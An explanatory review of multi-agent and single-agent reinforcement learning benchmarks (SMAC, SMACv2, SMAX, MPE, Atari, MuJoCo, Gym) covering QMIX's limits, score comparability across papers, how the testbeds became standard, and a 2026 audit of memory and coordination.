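The first agent's best action is A if its partner chooses A, but B or C otherwise. QMIX can't represent this because, in any given situation, it ranks each agent's actions in one order regardless of what the partner does at that moment. In Hu and colleagues' example, QMIX estimated a reward of −12 for every combination that includes A, even the one whose actual reward is 12, and 0 for the rest, so the agents avoided A and received 0.

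Learning can go wrong here. If the partner chooses A with probability p, the expected reward is 24p − 12 for A and −12p for either B or C, so A is the better choice only if p is above one third. Agents that start by choosing uniformly at random are exactly at that threshold, and a small drift towards B or C makes A look worse to both of them.

QMIX can sometimes learn a good policy even when it can't represent the table of rewards. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) give an example in which two agents each choose action A or B. The reward is 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B and 1 if they choose differently. QMIX gets some of these values wrong but still learns that both agents should choose B.

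SMAC seems to contain few traps like the table with 12 and −12. Hu and colleagues argue that its reward divides naturally among the agents, because each can take credit for its own damage, nearby agents can share the credit for a kill, and everyone benefits from a win. If they are right, one agent's success rarely comes at another's expense. The benchmark then happens to suit QMIX, and a high SMAC score is weak evidence that QMIX would work where an agent is punished for cooperating when the others don't.

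### How the scores rose

In the 2019 results, QMIX won at least 97% of battles in each of the five easy scenarios and 70% in 5m_vs_6m, but made real progress in only two of the five super hard scenarios. Independent Q-learning won 49% of battles in 5m_vs_6m and none in any super hard scenario. These results suggested that SMAC required centralised training.

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) challenged that conclusion with independent PPO, in which each agent estimates the return from its own observations but all agents share the same network weights. After 10 million steps, independent PPO clearly beat QMIX in three super hard scenarios, winning 80% of battles in corridor, 60% in 6h_vs_8z and 90% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

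The most important component was clipping, PPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of an action. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't compensate. Clipping may help by keeping each agent's behaviour from changing too suddenly for its teammates to adapt.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that giving the critic the full state made results substantially worse on several hard maps. Yu and colleagues didn't find this with MAPPO, probably in large part because MAPPO's central critic received the full state combined with details specific to each agent. With up to 10 million steps and six seeds, MAPPO had a median win rate of at least 84% on all 23 maps they tried. Independent PPO did about as well on nearly all of them.

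Hu and colleagues then asked how much of the reported progress over QMIX came from better algorithms. Many papers had proposed variants that loosen the monotonicity condition and had reported higher scores than QMIX. The variants also differed from QMIX in details such as the optimiser, network size and length of exploration, so Hu and colleagues changed these details in QMIX itself. In 6h_vs_8z, for example, reducing random exploration gradually over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38%.

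They next ran the same search for good settings on QMIX and its relatives, using two scenarios to choose one configuration per algorithm. QMIX averaged 94% over nine hard and super hard scenarios. Three variants, Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX, lost their earlier advantage, averaging between 90% and 93%. Even VDN, with its simple sum, reached 90%. The variants may still help with the problems they are meant for, like the 12 and −12 table, which SMAC hardly tests.

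The table compares median win rates in per cent. The tuned QMIX column shows the best results that Hu and colleagues reached with separate settings for each scenario, so it is closer to an upper limit than a typical score.

| Scenario | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | Independent PPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | Tuned QMIX, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
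| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 76 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 87 | 91 | 100 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 70 | 94 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 93 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 93 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

QMIX's scores differ more between papers than tuned QMIX's scores differ from MAPPO's. Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tuned QMIX for their comparisons. In the 6h_vs_8z scenario, Yu's team reported that it won 9% of battles, while Hu's team reported 93%, or 84% with the single configuration. A new method that beats QMIX by 20 points in this scenario may therefore have beaten only a poorly configured QMIX.

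### Which StarCraft?

The same algorithm can score differently on different versions of StarCraft II. WhiRL, the Oxford research group behind the benchmark, warns in the notes to its official *SMAC* software that performance is not always comparable between versions. The 2019 results come from version 4.6.2, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also used version 4.6. Many later researchers have used 4.10. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) also uses that version.

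WhiRL also published the data from its original training runs but now tells users not to compare new results with that data, because changes to the game have made it outdated. A researcher who compares a new method's result on version 4.10 with QMIX's 70% in 5m_vs_6m from the 2019 paper can't tell how much of the difference comes from those changes.

The size of this effect is also hard to estimate from published scores. Hu and colleagues report 98% in MMM2 for QMIX before their main changes, compared with 69% in 2019. But they had already increased the batch size from 32 episodes to 128 and collected experience from eight games at once, so the game version is only one possible cause. The safe approach is to rerun the baseline on the same version as the new method.

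### How much room is left?

By 2021 the best tuned methods had little room to improve on the original maps. Tuned QMIX won at least 90% of battles in all 15 scenarios that Hu and colleagues tested, and its win rate was lowest on 5m_vs_6m. In 2022, *SMACv2* described performance on SMAC as near-perfect and introduced a successor with randomly generated battles, partly because a policy that ignored its observations could win some of the original scenarios.

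The maps are less saturated when training is short. When MAPPO trained for only as many steps as RODE, a competing algorithm, it won 66% of battles in 5m_vs_6m instead of 89%, and 52% in MMM2 instead of 91%. Some recent work therefore uses SMAC to test sample efficiency. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents agents that learn a model of the battle. They won at least 85% of battles on several easy maps with little training data, but a competing method, MARIE, did slightly better on some hard maps after longer training.

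Researchers still report final win rates on the original maps, often alongside results on newer ones. *QSIM* reports results on eight original maps and on SMACv2. MACA, the method in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), did better overall than earlier methods on both benchmarks, but its clearest lead was on SMACv2. This would be expected if most methods already score close to the maximum on the original maps. A high win rate on those maps now mainly shows that an implementation works.

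### Opponents that vary

A team that always faces the same attack command can learn to exploit it. *MARPO* (2025), which introduces a new policy-gradient method, attributes overfitting and poor generalisation to SMAC's limited range of opponents. Simple Tag has a similar problem, since a predator's score depends on which prey it chases.

SMAC-Hard, released by Deng and colleagues in 2024, replaces the single opponent with several. Researchers can script enemy strategies and have the software choose among them at random, so the agents don't know in advance which they will face. Researchers can also let a second learning team control the enemies. According to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SMAC-Hard also includes a separate "black-box" test of how agents cope with varied opponents.

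*SLICR* takes this further by training several enemy teams, freezing them and using them as a population of opponents. Its results depend on which enemies the researchers trained, so anyone reproducing them would need the same frozen opponents. The name SMAC-Hard can also be confusing, because four of the original scenarios are labelled "hard" and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses "SMAC-Hard+" for scenarios in which the enemies still follow the built-in script.

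### SMAX, a faster re-creation

StarCraft II runs slowly. With random actions, Rutherford and colleagues measured 83 steps per second in the 2s3z scenario and 27 in 27m_vs_30m. Their JAX library includes SMAX, a re-creation of SMAC that runs without the StarCraft II engine. In SMAX, a single copy of 2s3z runs at 540 steps per second, and 10,000 copies on a graphics card reach a combined 2.7 million. Training one team with PPO was 31 times faster in SMAX than in SMAC.

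SMAX only approximates the real game. It includes the original scenarios but simplifies how units move and fight. It also uses a different scripted opponent, which Rutherford and colleagues designed to be harder to exploit. A 90% win rate in SMAX's 5m_vs_6m is therefore not equivalent to 90% in SMAC's, even though the scenario has the same name and number of marines.

SMAX's flexibility makes some experiments easier. Rutherford and colleagues point out that two learning teams can fight each other in SMAX, which takes considerable engineering in SMAC. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used SMAX to keep a scenario fixed while changing several aspects of the enemy's behaviour. If a team's win rate then falls, the opponent must be the cause, since the armies and the map are the same.

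## How did these four become the standard testbeds?

The four testbeds became standard between 2012 and 2019. Their creators released the code for the tasks along with scores for several algorithms, so anyone with a new method could run the same tasks and compare. Others had done this before without much effect, but by now neural networks had begun to do well on Atari games, and many researchers were suddenly looking for somewhere to test similar methods. Once enough papers reported scores on the same tasks, anyone who chose different ones had few published results to compare with.

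### Mountain Car and home-made Pong

Before 2012, the tests researchers shared were small. In Mountain Car, which dates from 1990, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to build speed. The whole state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm using a motor at its middle joint.

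Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, call both problems staples of the Reinforcement Learning competition, which began in 2004. They objected that researchers had designed nearly all such tests, so the tests reflected the research already under way. They also objected that the agents received tidy variables such as positions, so they never had to interpret raw images.

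For larger problems, researchers often built their own versions, so two papers with results on "Pong" could be about very different tasks. Before the ALE, one group wrote its own Pong simulator, another used black-and-white images, and others described the game with five or six numbers. Atari's Pong can easily last 10,000 steps, while episodes in other research problems lasted 200 to 1,000.

Shared software also existed. The competitions of 2008 and 2009 used RL-Glue, an interface that connected agents to environments even if they were written in different programming languages. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lists more than a dozen earlier libraries and test suites, two of which included tasks for a humanoid robot. None of these became a standard on the scale of the ALE, so a common interface and a set of tasks were evidently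 not enough to create one.

### A benchmark with room to improve

Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied, interesting to people and made by others. To keep their own preferences out of the selection, they started from a Wikipedia list of 381 Atari games, narrowed it to 123 suitable ones, and drew 50 at random for the final test. They tuned their algorithms on five other games.

They released the code for these algorithms along with the ALE. The scores showed that the learning methods of the time had much room for improvement. In Asterix, the best learning agent averaged 987 points, while a planning program that used the emulator to try out future moves averaged 290,700, although it needed about 15 seconds to choose each action.

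DQN then showed that learning agents could improve a great deal. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that most researchers had considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students' theses had confirmed this view. By 2013, graphics cards were fast enough to train a simple network on the pixels of Atari games. The *Nature* paper on DQN followed in 2015, and two of its authors, Bellemare and Veness, had helped create the ALE.

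The first workshop on general learning in video games took place the same year. In 2017, Machado and colleagues wrote that hundreds of papers had used the ALE. DQN and the benchmark made each other better known, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to this growth.

### From 31 control tasks to one interface

Robot control researchers had no equivalent of the ALE, so Duan and colleagues put together 31 tasks: five classic problems, fifteen versions of those problems with missing or unreliable information, seven tasks in which a body had to run or swim, and four in which a body had to navigate a maze or collect food. They compared eight algorithms with five seeds each and released all the code.

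The running tasks showed clear differences between the algorithms. On Hopper, TRPO averaged a return of 1,183 over training, compared with 714 for REINFORCE, a simple older policy-gradient method, and 267 for DDPG. On HalfCheetah, DDPG did best with 2,149, ahead of TRPO's 1,914. In the maze tasks, no algorithm scored above zero.

Locomotion tasks became the standard test instead of mazes. Gym adapted a few of its robot tasks from this suite, but the eleven MuJoCo tasks in its successor, Gymnasium, don't include mazes, and those are in a separate package. One likely reason is that researchers can't show that a new method is better than an old one on a task where both score zero. The selection favoured tasks that the algorithms of 2016 could already partly do.

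In the same year, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, put Atari games, MuJoCo robots, classic control problems and the board game Go behind a single interface. Any agent could then interact with any task through the same few lines:

```
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
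```

To move from Mountain Car to Hopper, a researcher changes the task name used to create `env` and keeps this loop the same. Each environment also specifies the form of its observations and actions, so the program can determine how many inputs and outputs its network needs. The algorithm must still suit the task, however, and DQN can't control Hopper's continuous torques directly.

Brockman and colleagues deliberately defined no interface for the agent, because some algorithms update after every step and others after a batch of episodes. They also gave each task a version number and promised to increase it whenever the task changed.

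The Gym website had a scoreboard for every task, partly inspired by the machine-learning contest site Kaggle. Unlike a Kaggle contest, Gym had no hidden test answers, so a high score could mean only that someone had tuned an algorithm to that task. Brockman and colleagues asked users to submit a description of their method and a link to their code so that others could check the results.

Gym's interface mattered much more than its scoreboards. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) calls Gym indispensable to any discussion of experiments in the field. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) says it lets researchers test algorithms on many environments "without any integration effort". RL-Glue had offered a common interface years earlier, but Gym arrived when interest in deep reinforcement learning was growing fast, and it included the Atari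 games that researchers wanted to use.

### A paid engine and a change of maintainers

Gym was free, but its MuJoCo tasks needed a paid engine. Todorov's company, Roboti, sold yearly licences for it and gave students free ones. In 2017 OpenAI released Roboschool, which included free substitutes for several of these tasks, but most researchers kept reporting results on the MuJoCo versions because they could compare those results with scores already published.

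DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it free to use, then released the source code in May 2022. The tasks had already been standard for years, so free access can't explain how they became popular, though it may have brought in more users.

Gym also got new maintainers in 2021, who later moved all further development to a copy called Gymnasium. On Gym's code page, they asked users to switch and announced that Gym would receive no more updates. The Farama Foundation opened on 25 October 2022 as a nonprofit home for Gymnasium and other reinforcement learning libraries (Farama Foundation, 2022).

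Switching was easy because most programs needed only one line changed. The main interface change replaced the single `done` signal in the loop above with separate signals for termination and truncation. Towers and colleagues also made it easier to run many copies of a task at once. The fastest way to run them depends on the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, running each copy in its own process was slower than running the copies one after another, because starting and coordinating the processes took longer than simulating the simple physics.

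### The multi-agent benchmarks follow the same recipe

Gym supported only one agent. In 2016, Brockman and colleagues listed multi-agent tasks as future work, and according to *Unified Distributed Environment* these were still missing in 2022. Multi-agent researchers therefore kept writing a separate interface for each task.

*PettingZoo* reports that Google Scholar listed 9,480 new papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, but only five multi-agent libraries had large user bases. By comparison, 669 software packages depended on Gym. That count is only a rough measure of use, since many of the packages may have had few users, but the difference is very large.

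PettingZoo was meant to be a multi-agent version of Gym. In its main interface the agents act one after another, whereas most earlier interfaces collected all the agents' actions and applied them together. Acting in turn is closer to how the code runs and makes some mistakes easier to notice.

In a game called Pursuit, eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders. The code moved the pursuers, moved the evaders at random, and then checked which evaders had been caught. Researchers used the game for a long time without noticing that a surrounded evader could escape before the pursuers got their reward, which made the reward depend partly on luck. Swapping the order of two lines of code raised the learned policy's expected reward by up to 22%.

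Samvelyan and colleagues created SMAC to repeat the success of the single-agent benchmarks. They wrote in 2019 that the ALE and MuJoCo had helped single-agent research move beyond toy problems, while most papers on cooperative agents still used one-off tests. They argued that these tests were often too simple or suited to the algorithm proposed in the same paper.

Like the ALE paper, "The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" presented a fixed set of tasks with scores for several algorithms. It added guidelines for evaluation and PyMARL, a free library of algorithms that others could build on. Its tasks are cooperative, partly because scores on a competitive task like Simple Tag depend on the opponent, which makes them hard to interpret.

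SMAC is open to their second complaint, though. Much the same team had developed QMIX on StarCraft battles a year earlier, and SMAC's rewards seem to suit QMIX's assumptions. The team may not have intended to favour its algorithm, since anyone who builds a test from problems they already work on will tend to include problems their methods can handle.

MPE became a standard with less planning. Lowe and colleagues released it to test one algorithm, a practice that Samvelyan and colleagues criticised, but other researchers used it anyway.

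Neither MPE nor SMAC has had quite the standing that Atari had in single-agent research. *SMACv2* reported in 2022 that multi-agent researchers had used SMAC extensively, but a few months later *SMAClite* still found no consensus on a standard benchmark for cooperative agents. One practical obstacle was that adding a scenario to SMAC required learning StarCraft II's map editor.

### Why these four?

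The table compares the testbeds on some of the features that might explain their success.

| Testbed | Free code for the tasks | Open-source engine | Algorithms released with the tasks | Famous game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | yes | yes | simple learners and planners | yes |
| MuJoCo tasks | yes | only since 2022 | TRPO, DDPG and six others | no |
| MPE | yes | yes | MADDPG | no |
| SMAC | yes | no | QMIX and others | yes |

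All four have free task code and published algorithms. At least one creator of each benchmark also helped develop an algorithm that did well on it. Bellemare and Veness, who helped create the Atari benchmark, also worked on DQN. John Schulman, who developed TRPO, worked on both the 31-task comparison and Gym. The teams that developed MADDPG and QMIX released MPE and SMAC, respectively. A strong algorithm gives other researchers a score to beat and often some code to start from. That probably matters more than having a neutral set of tasks with weak baselines.

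Famous games helped with publicity. Amii, the Alberta institute that hosts the *Arcade Learning Environment*, says on the project's page that games are a relatable way to show artificial intelligence to a broad audience. People can see at a glance whether an agent is playing Breakout well. But a benchmark didn't need famous tasks to become standard, since few people outside the field had heard of MuJoCo's Hopper or Particle World's Simple Spread.

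In 2012 the ALE could run at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times the speed of the console. At that rate, the emulator needs a little over nine hours to run the standard 200 million frames. This speed made large experiments possible for people without a robot or a laboratory.

Training the network, however, takes much longer than emulating the game. Machado and colleagues give this as one reason researchers copied older scores from other papers even when the rules had been different. Someone who can't rerun the older methods has to use tasks that already have scores.

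That need for comparison is also the best-documented social pressure to use the standard benchmarks. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that most reinforcement learning papers since the ALE's release had used it, and that it was therefore "crucial" to use it too. It is harder to show how often reviewers insist on standard benchmark results, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a method is better than DQN has a reason to ask for Atari scores, and an author who expects this has a reason to include them.

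### Who uses them in 2026?

In the largest recent study of reinforcement learning environments, Luo and colleagues evaluated 2,183 papers and examined more than 200 environments in detail. They describe a shift from physical simulations and games towards language-based tasks, such as operating a website or calling a software tool. They also write that researchers often choose an environment because it is popular, not because it suits their question. They make this claim in their introduction and did not measure it, but it fits the history of the four testbeds.

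The study is less useful for measuring how many researchers still use Atari or SMAC. Luo and colleagues selected the 200 environments as milestones, so well-known ones are bound to be prominent. A random sample of recent papers would give a better estimate.

Researchers still use the multi-agent testbeds. In late 2026, *MASTARS* and *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) both tested new methods on MPE, SMAC and SMACv2. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST contributed to both papers, so the two are weak evidence of how widely the testbeds are used.

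Both papers also use the old tasks for a new purpose, offline learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't collect more. Lee and colleagues took their procedure and list of competing methods from an earlier paper, which made it easy to compare results. Their method had the highest average return on five SMAC scenarios, 16.7 against 15.6 for the next best, and on Simple Spread, 82.6 against 65.8. On SMACv2 it reached 11.9, below the best method's 14.0.

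Offline learning makes some of the old scenarios hard again. In a battle between two teams of three marines, seven of the nine methods had returns between 19.1 and 20.0 when they learned from recordings of good play. With recordings of poor play, the returns ranged from 3.4 to 16.4.

### Learning a reward from human judgments

Some researchers have used the standard tasks to study questions that have little to do with high scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked whether an agent could learn a task without being given its reward, which is useful when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Their method repeats these steps:

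1. The agent acts in the environment and tries to maximise the reward that a second network predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The second network adjusts its predictions so that the preferred clips receive higher total rewards.

If the network predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for two clips, the model assumes that a person will prefer the first with probability

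e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For instance, predicted totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73. If the person picks the second clip, the network lowers its estimate for the first and raises its estimate for the second.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games. With about 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With about 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari agents learned a good deal in most games but often scored lower than agents trained on the game score. The people giving feedback saw less than 1% of the agents' experience and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task.

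Standard benchmarks suited this experiment because they already had a reward, which the researchers could hide from the agent and then use to check what it had learned. They could also replace the person with a program that always preferred the clip with more reward, which let them test how the number of comparisons affected the result without collecting more human judgments. To show that the method could also work where no reward existed, they taught Hopper to do backflips with about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Developers later used the same basic approach to train language models.

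### Can language models play Atari?

The Atari games have recently become a test for vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 fast-moving games whose rules a person can understand from a 30-second clip. It tests nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ten 30-second runs per game.

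Before each decision, the model receives a written explanation of the game, the current picture and some earlier moments, such as the last three in which the score changed. It writes some brief reasoning and then chooses one to ten actions. Each action lasts three frames, which Fu and colleagues count as a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model generates its response, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage.

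Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models, and random play was consistently near the bottom. For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could also test existing agents that had been trained on that game with PPO. These agents came first in 14 of the 16 games.

The PPO agents in this comparison had practised the game, while the language models had only read the instructions and played for half a minute, so the result doesn't show that a language model would learn Breakout more slowly than PPO if it could practise too. The scores also can't be compared with those in the usual Atari tables, because the runs are so short and the emulator doesn't use sticky actions. All nine models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the gap may already be smaller.

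The models' mistakes are more informative than their ranking. They often misjudged which way an object was moving, even with several pictures of it and as much time as they needed. Some kept repeating the same sequence of actions when the prompt contained the entire history of the game. That history could exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that a model processes), compared with about 5,000 for the shorter selection of past moments. In Breakout, a model that lost the ball sometimes failed to recognize that it had to serve a new one and waited with no ball in play. A line of text reporting the lost life could help it recover.

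## Do the cooperative benchmarks require memory and coordination?

Only some do. In many of the original SMAC scenarios, a team can win by following a fixed sequence of actions without observing the battle. SMACv2 removed this shortcut by changing the armies and starting positions in every episode. A 2026 audit of 37 cooperative scenarios found that memory clearly helped in 16. These included every MPE and StarCraft-style scenario it covered and very few others.

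Researchers usually describe these tasks as Dec-POMDPs, in which each agent has to infer from a partial view what is happening and what its teammates will do. If a team can win without making these inferences, its win rate is not evidence that its algorithm can handle Dec-POMDPs.

### Winning battles by the clock

The Brute, an algorithm that memorises a sequence of actions, scored well on Atari games when nothing in them was random. The same approach can work for teams, because every agent has access to the timestep and can follow its part of a memorised plan without any other observations.

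In *SMACv2*, Ellis and colleagues tested how far this works in SMAC. They trained open-loop teams, whose agents knew only the current time step and their own identity, and compared them with teams that also received the usual observations. They started with MAPPO, then tried QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved. The table describes the results in words because the paper plots the win rates without listing exact figures.

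| Scenario | Open-loop MAPPO | Open-loop QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | as good as with observations | not tested |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | high win rate, but well below the team with observations | good, but well below the team with observations |
| MMM2 | not completely solved | good |
| 2c_vs_64zg | learned nothing | good |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | no good policy | no good policy |

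A high win rate in this test proves that a nearly fixed plan often wins the map, so a high score on that map can't show whether agents can react to what they see. The map may still be hard, since agents have to discover tactics such as focused fire during training. Ordinary agents could ignore their observations and still often win, but the test doesn't show whether they do.

A low open-loop win rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because an algorithm can fail to find a plan that works. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing in 2c_vs_64zg, yet open-loop QMIX found a good plan there. Corridor may also have a winning plan that neither algorithm found.

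The open-loop agents still received SMAC's list of legal actions, which gave them some information about which enemies were alive and in range. Their win rates might have been lower without it.

Ellis and colleagues also trained a second network to reproduce QMIX's estimates of the team's return with all information about the units hidden from it. In corridor, its typical error was 7.8% of the average estimate, compared with 3.7% when nothing was hidden. The error was largest in 5m_vs_6m, at 21%, compared with 14% when nothing was hidden.

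These small errors suggest that battles on a given map go much the same way each time. They are weaker evidence that agents don't need their observations, because a team that nearly always wins after about the same number of steps has a predictable return even if it wins by reacting to every enemy move. Open-loop agents failed in corridor, even though the return there is easy to predict.

### What SMACv2 changed

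SMACv2 makes three changes to the battles:

1. **Random units.** The software draws each team's units from three types, with fixed probabilities. If the teams are the same size, both get the same units.
2. **Random positions.** In some episodes the two armies start as mirror images on opposite sides of the map. In others the agents start in the middle, with enemies around them along the diagonals.
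3. **Corrected ranges.** SMAC gave every unit the same sight and attack range. SMACv2 uses the game's own values for each type, with a minimum attack range of 2 because close fighters would otherwise find it too hard to attack.

There are 15 scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races, ranging from 5 units against 5 to 20 against 23. An agent might be a Marine at the edge of the map in one episode and a healer in the centre in the next, so memorising a sequence of actions helps little. Unit types and starting positions have the same probabilities in training and testing, so agents meet new combinations of familiar units but never a new kind of unit.

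Ellis and colleagues repeated the open-loop test with MAPPO, which found no good policy on any of the maps. With observations, the standard algorithms won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal but very few when outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. Independent PPO did about as well as MAPPO, which suggests that the central critic added little. All of these results come from three seeds and 10 million steps.

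Randomness forces agents to observe the battle, but not to rely on one another. In SMAC, an agent can see farther than it can shoot, so it usually sees for itself whatever it needs to choose a target. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something relevant to a teammate's choice that the teammate can neither see nor work out.

SMACv2 has a separate version, the extended partial observability challenge, in which agents may lack information that a teammate has. Six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally. Each teammate has a probability p of seeing that enemy when it comes into range, and otherwise can't see it for the rest of the episode. The recommended setting is p = 0. The agents can't send messages, so a teammate has to infer where the enemy is from the first agent's behavior.

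This version also removes the list of legal actions. With the list, hiding the enemies made little difference to the win rate. Without it, teams nearly solved some maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0.

### SMACv2 scores in 2026

Recent scores on SMACv2 leave more room for improvement than those on the original maps, but they vary widely between papers. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, QMIX won 36.8% of battles between two teams of five Protoss units, MAPPO won 47.5% and MAGIC won 66.5%. On the original 5m_vs_6m map, MAGIC won 95.6%.

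*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores in the same scenario, with 70.2% for QMIX, 54.6% for independent PPO and about 89% for its own model. That model is a single transformer trained on recorded expert play in SMACv2, a football game and a robot navigation task. The two papers' QMIX scores differ by 33 percentage points, much as earlier papers' scores differed on the original maps.

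Win rates are much lower after short training. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports win rates of 26.0% for QMIX and 17.7% for MAPPO in the same Protoss scenario after about 3 million steps. When ten Terran units faced eleven, QMIX won 5.2% of games after 1.6 million steps, and MAPPO won 1.0% after 2.3 million.

SMACv2 also kept SMAC's rewards, which suit QMIX. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this is why a new method without QMIX's restriction barely improved on QMIX. The new method earned a slightly higher return on SMACv2 but won about as many battles as QMIX. The paper treats return as the better measure because agents train to maximise it. This is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but as in SMAC, a higher return does not necessarily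 mean more wins.

### How the 2026 audit worked

The open-loop test shows whether a team can do without observations, but it doesn't measure how much agents use memory or how they coordinate. Tessera and colleagues designed measures for both and applied them to 37 scenarios. They trained agents with independent PPO and also with MAPPO, except in scenarios where full observability made MAPPO redundant. They ran each algorithm with and without memory, using ten seeds and separately tuned settings for each scenario.

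The simplest measure is the gain from memory:

gain = J(policy with memory) − J(policy without memory)

J is the average return in test episodes. Tessera and colleagues paired runs with the same seed and algorithm, then used a statistical test to check whether the gains were reliably above zero.

An agent can score better with memory for reasons unrelated to what it remembers, such as easier training. A second measure, history use, therefore checks whether the memory affects the agent's choices:

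history use = I(M; A | O) / H(A | O)

M is the agent's memory, A its action and O its current observation. H(A | O) measures how uncertain someone who sees only the current observation would be about the action, and I(M; A | O) measures how much also seeing the memory would reduce that uncertainty. Suppose an observation leaves two actions equally likely. History use is 1 if the memory determines which one the agent will take, and 0 if the two remain equally likely given the memory.

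Three more measures work the same way but involve a teammate. The table shows the values for MAPPO agents with memory in SMAX's version of 5m_vs_6m.

| Measure | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| History use | how far an agent's memory helps predict its action, beyond its current observation | 0.09 |
| Private information flow | how far a teammate's history and current observation help predict the agent's action, beyond the agent's own | 0.05 |
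| Same-step coupling | how far two agents' simultaneous actions are linked, beyond what their current observations explain | 0.02 |
| Influence over time | how far a teammate's past helps predict the agent's action, beyond the agent's own past | 0.10 |

These estimates are biased and can be above zero even when no link exists. To correct for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, which destroys any real link, and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if the real value was higher than the average shuffled value for at least one agent in at least one training set-up.

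This criterion is easy to meet, because about half of purely random results would exceed their own average, and each scenario had several chances to pass. A property that counts as present may also be very weak. The results are therefore better evidence that a property is absent than that it is present, though only for agents trained with these two algorithms.

### Where memory helped

The table gives the number of scenarios in which each property appeared.

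| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

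Memory failed to help in 21 scenarios, 16 of which are kitchen layouts from the two versions of Overcooked, a game in which cooks prepare meals together. The overall figure of 43% therefore depends a good deal on how many Overcooked layouts the audit included. Applying it to MPE or the StarCraft-style maps would be misleading, because memory helped in all of those scenarios.

In the original Overcooked, the agents can see everything, which would explain why memory didn't help. In MaBrax, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated robot like those in the MuJoCo tasks. The current joint angles and speeds are probably enough to choose good torques.

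More surprisingly, the gain from memory was not statistically significant in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and have to learn about their own from hints. History use was still above the shuffled level, as it was in all 37 scenarios, so an agent's memory can affect its actions without improving its score. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms used memory poorly in this game, so a better algorithm might benefit from it.

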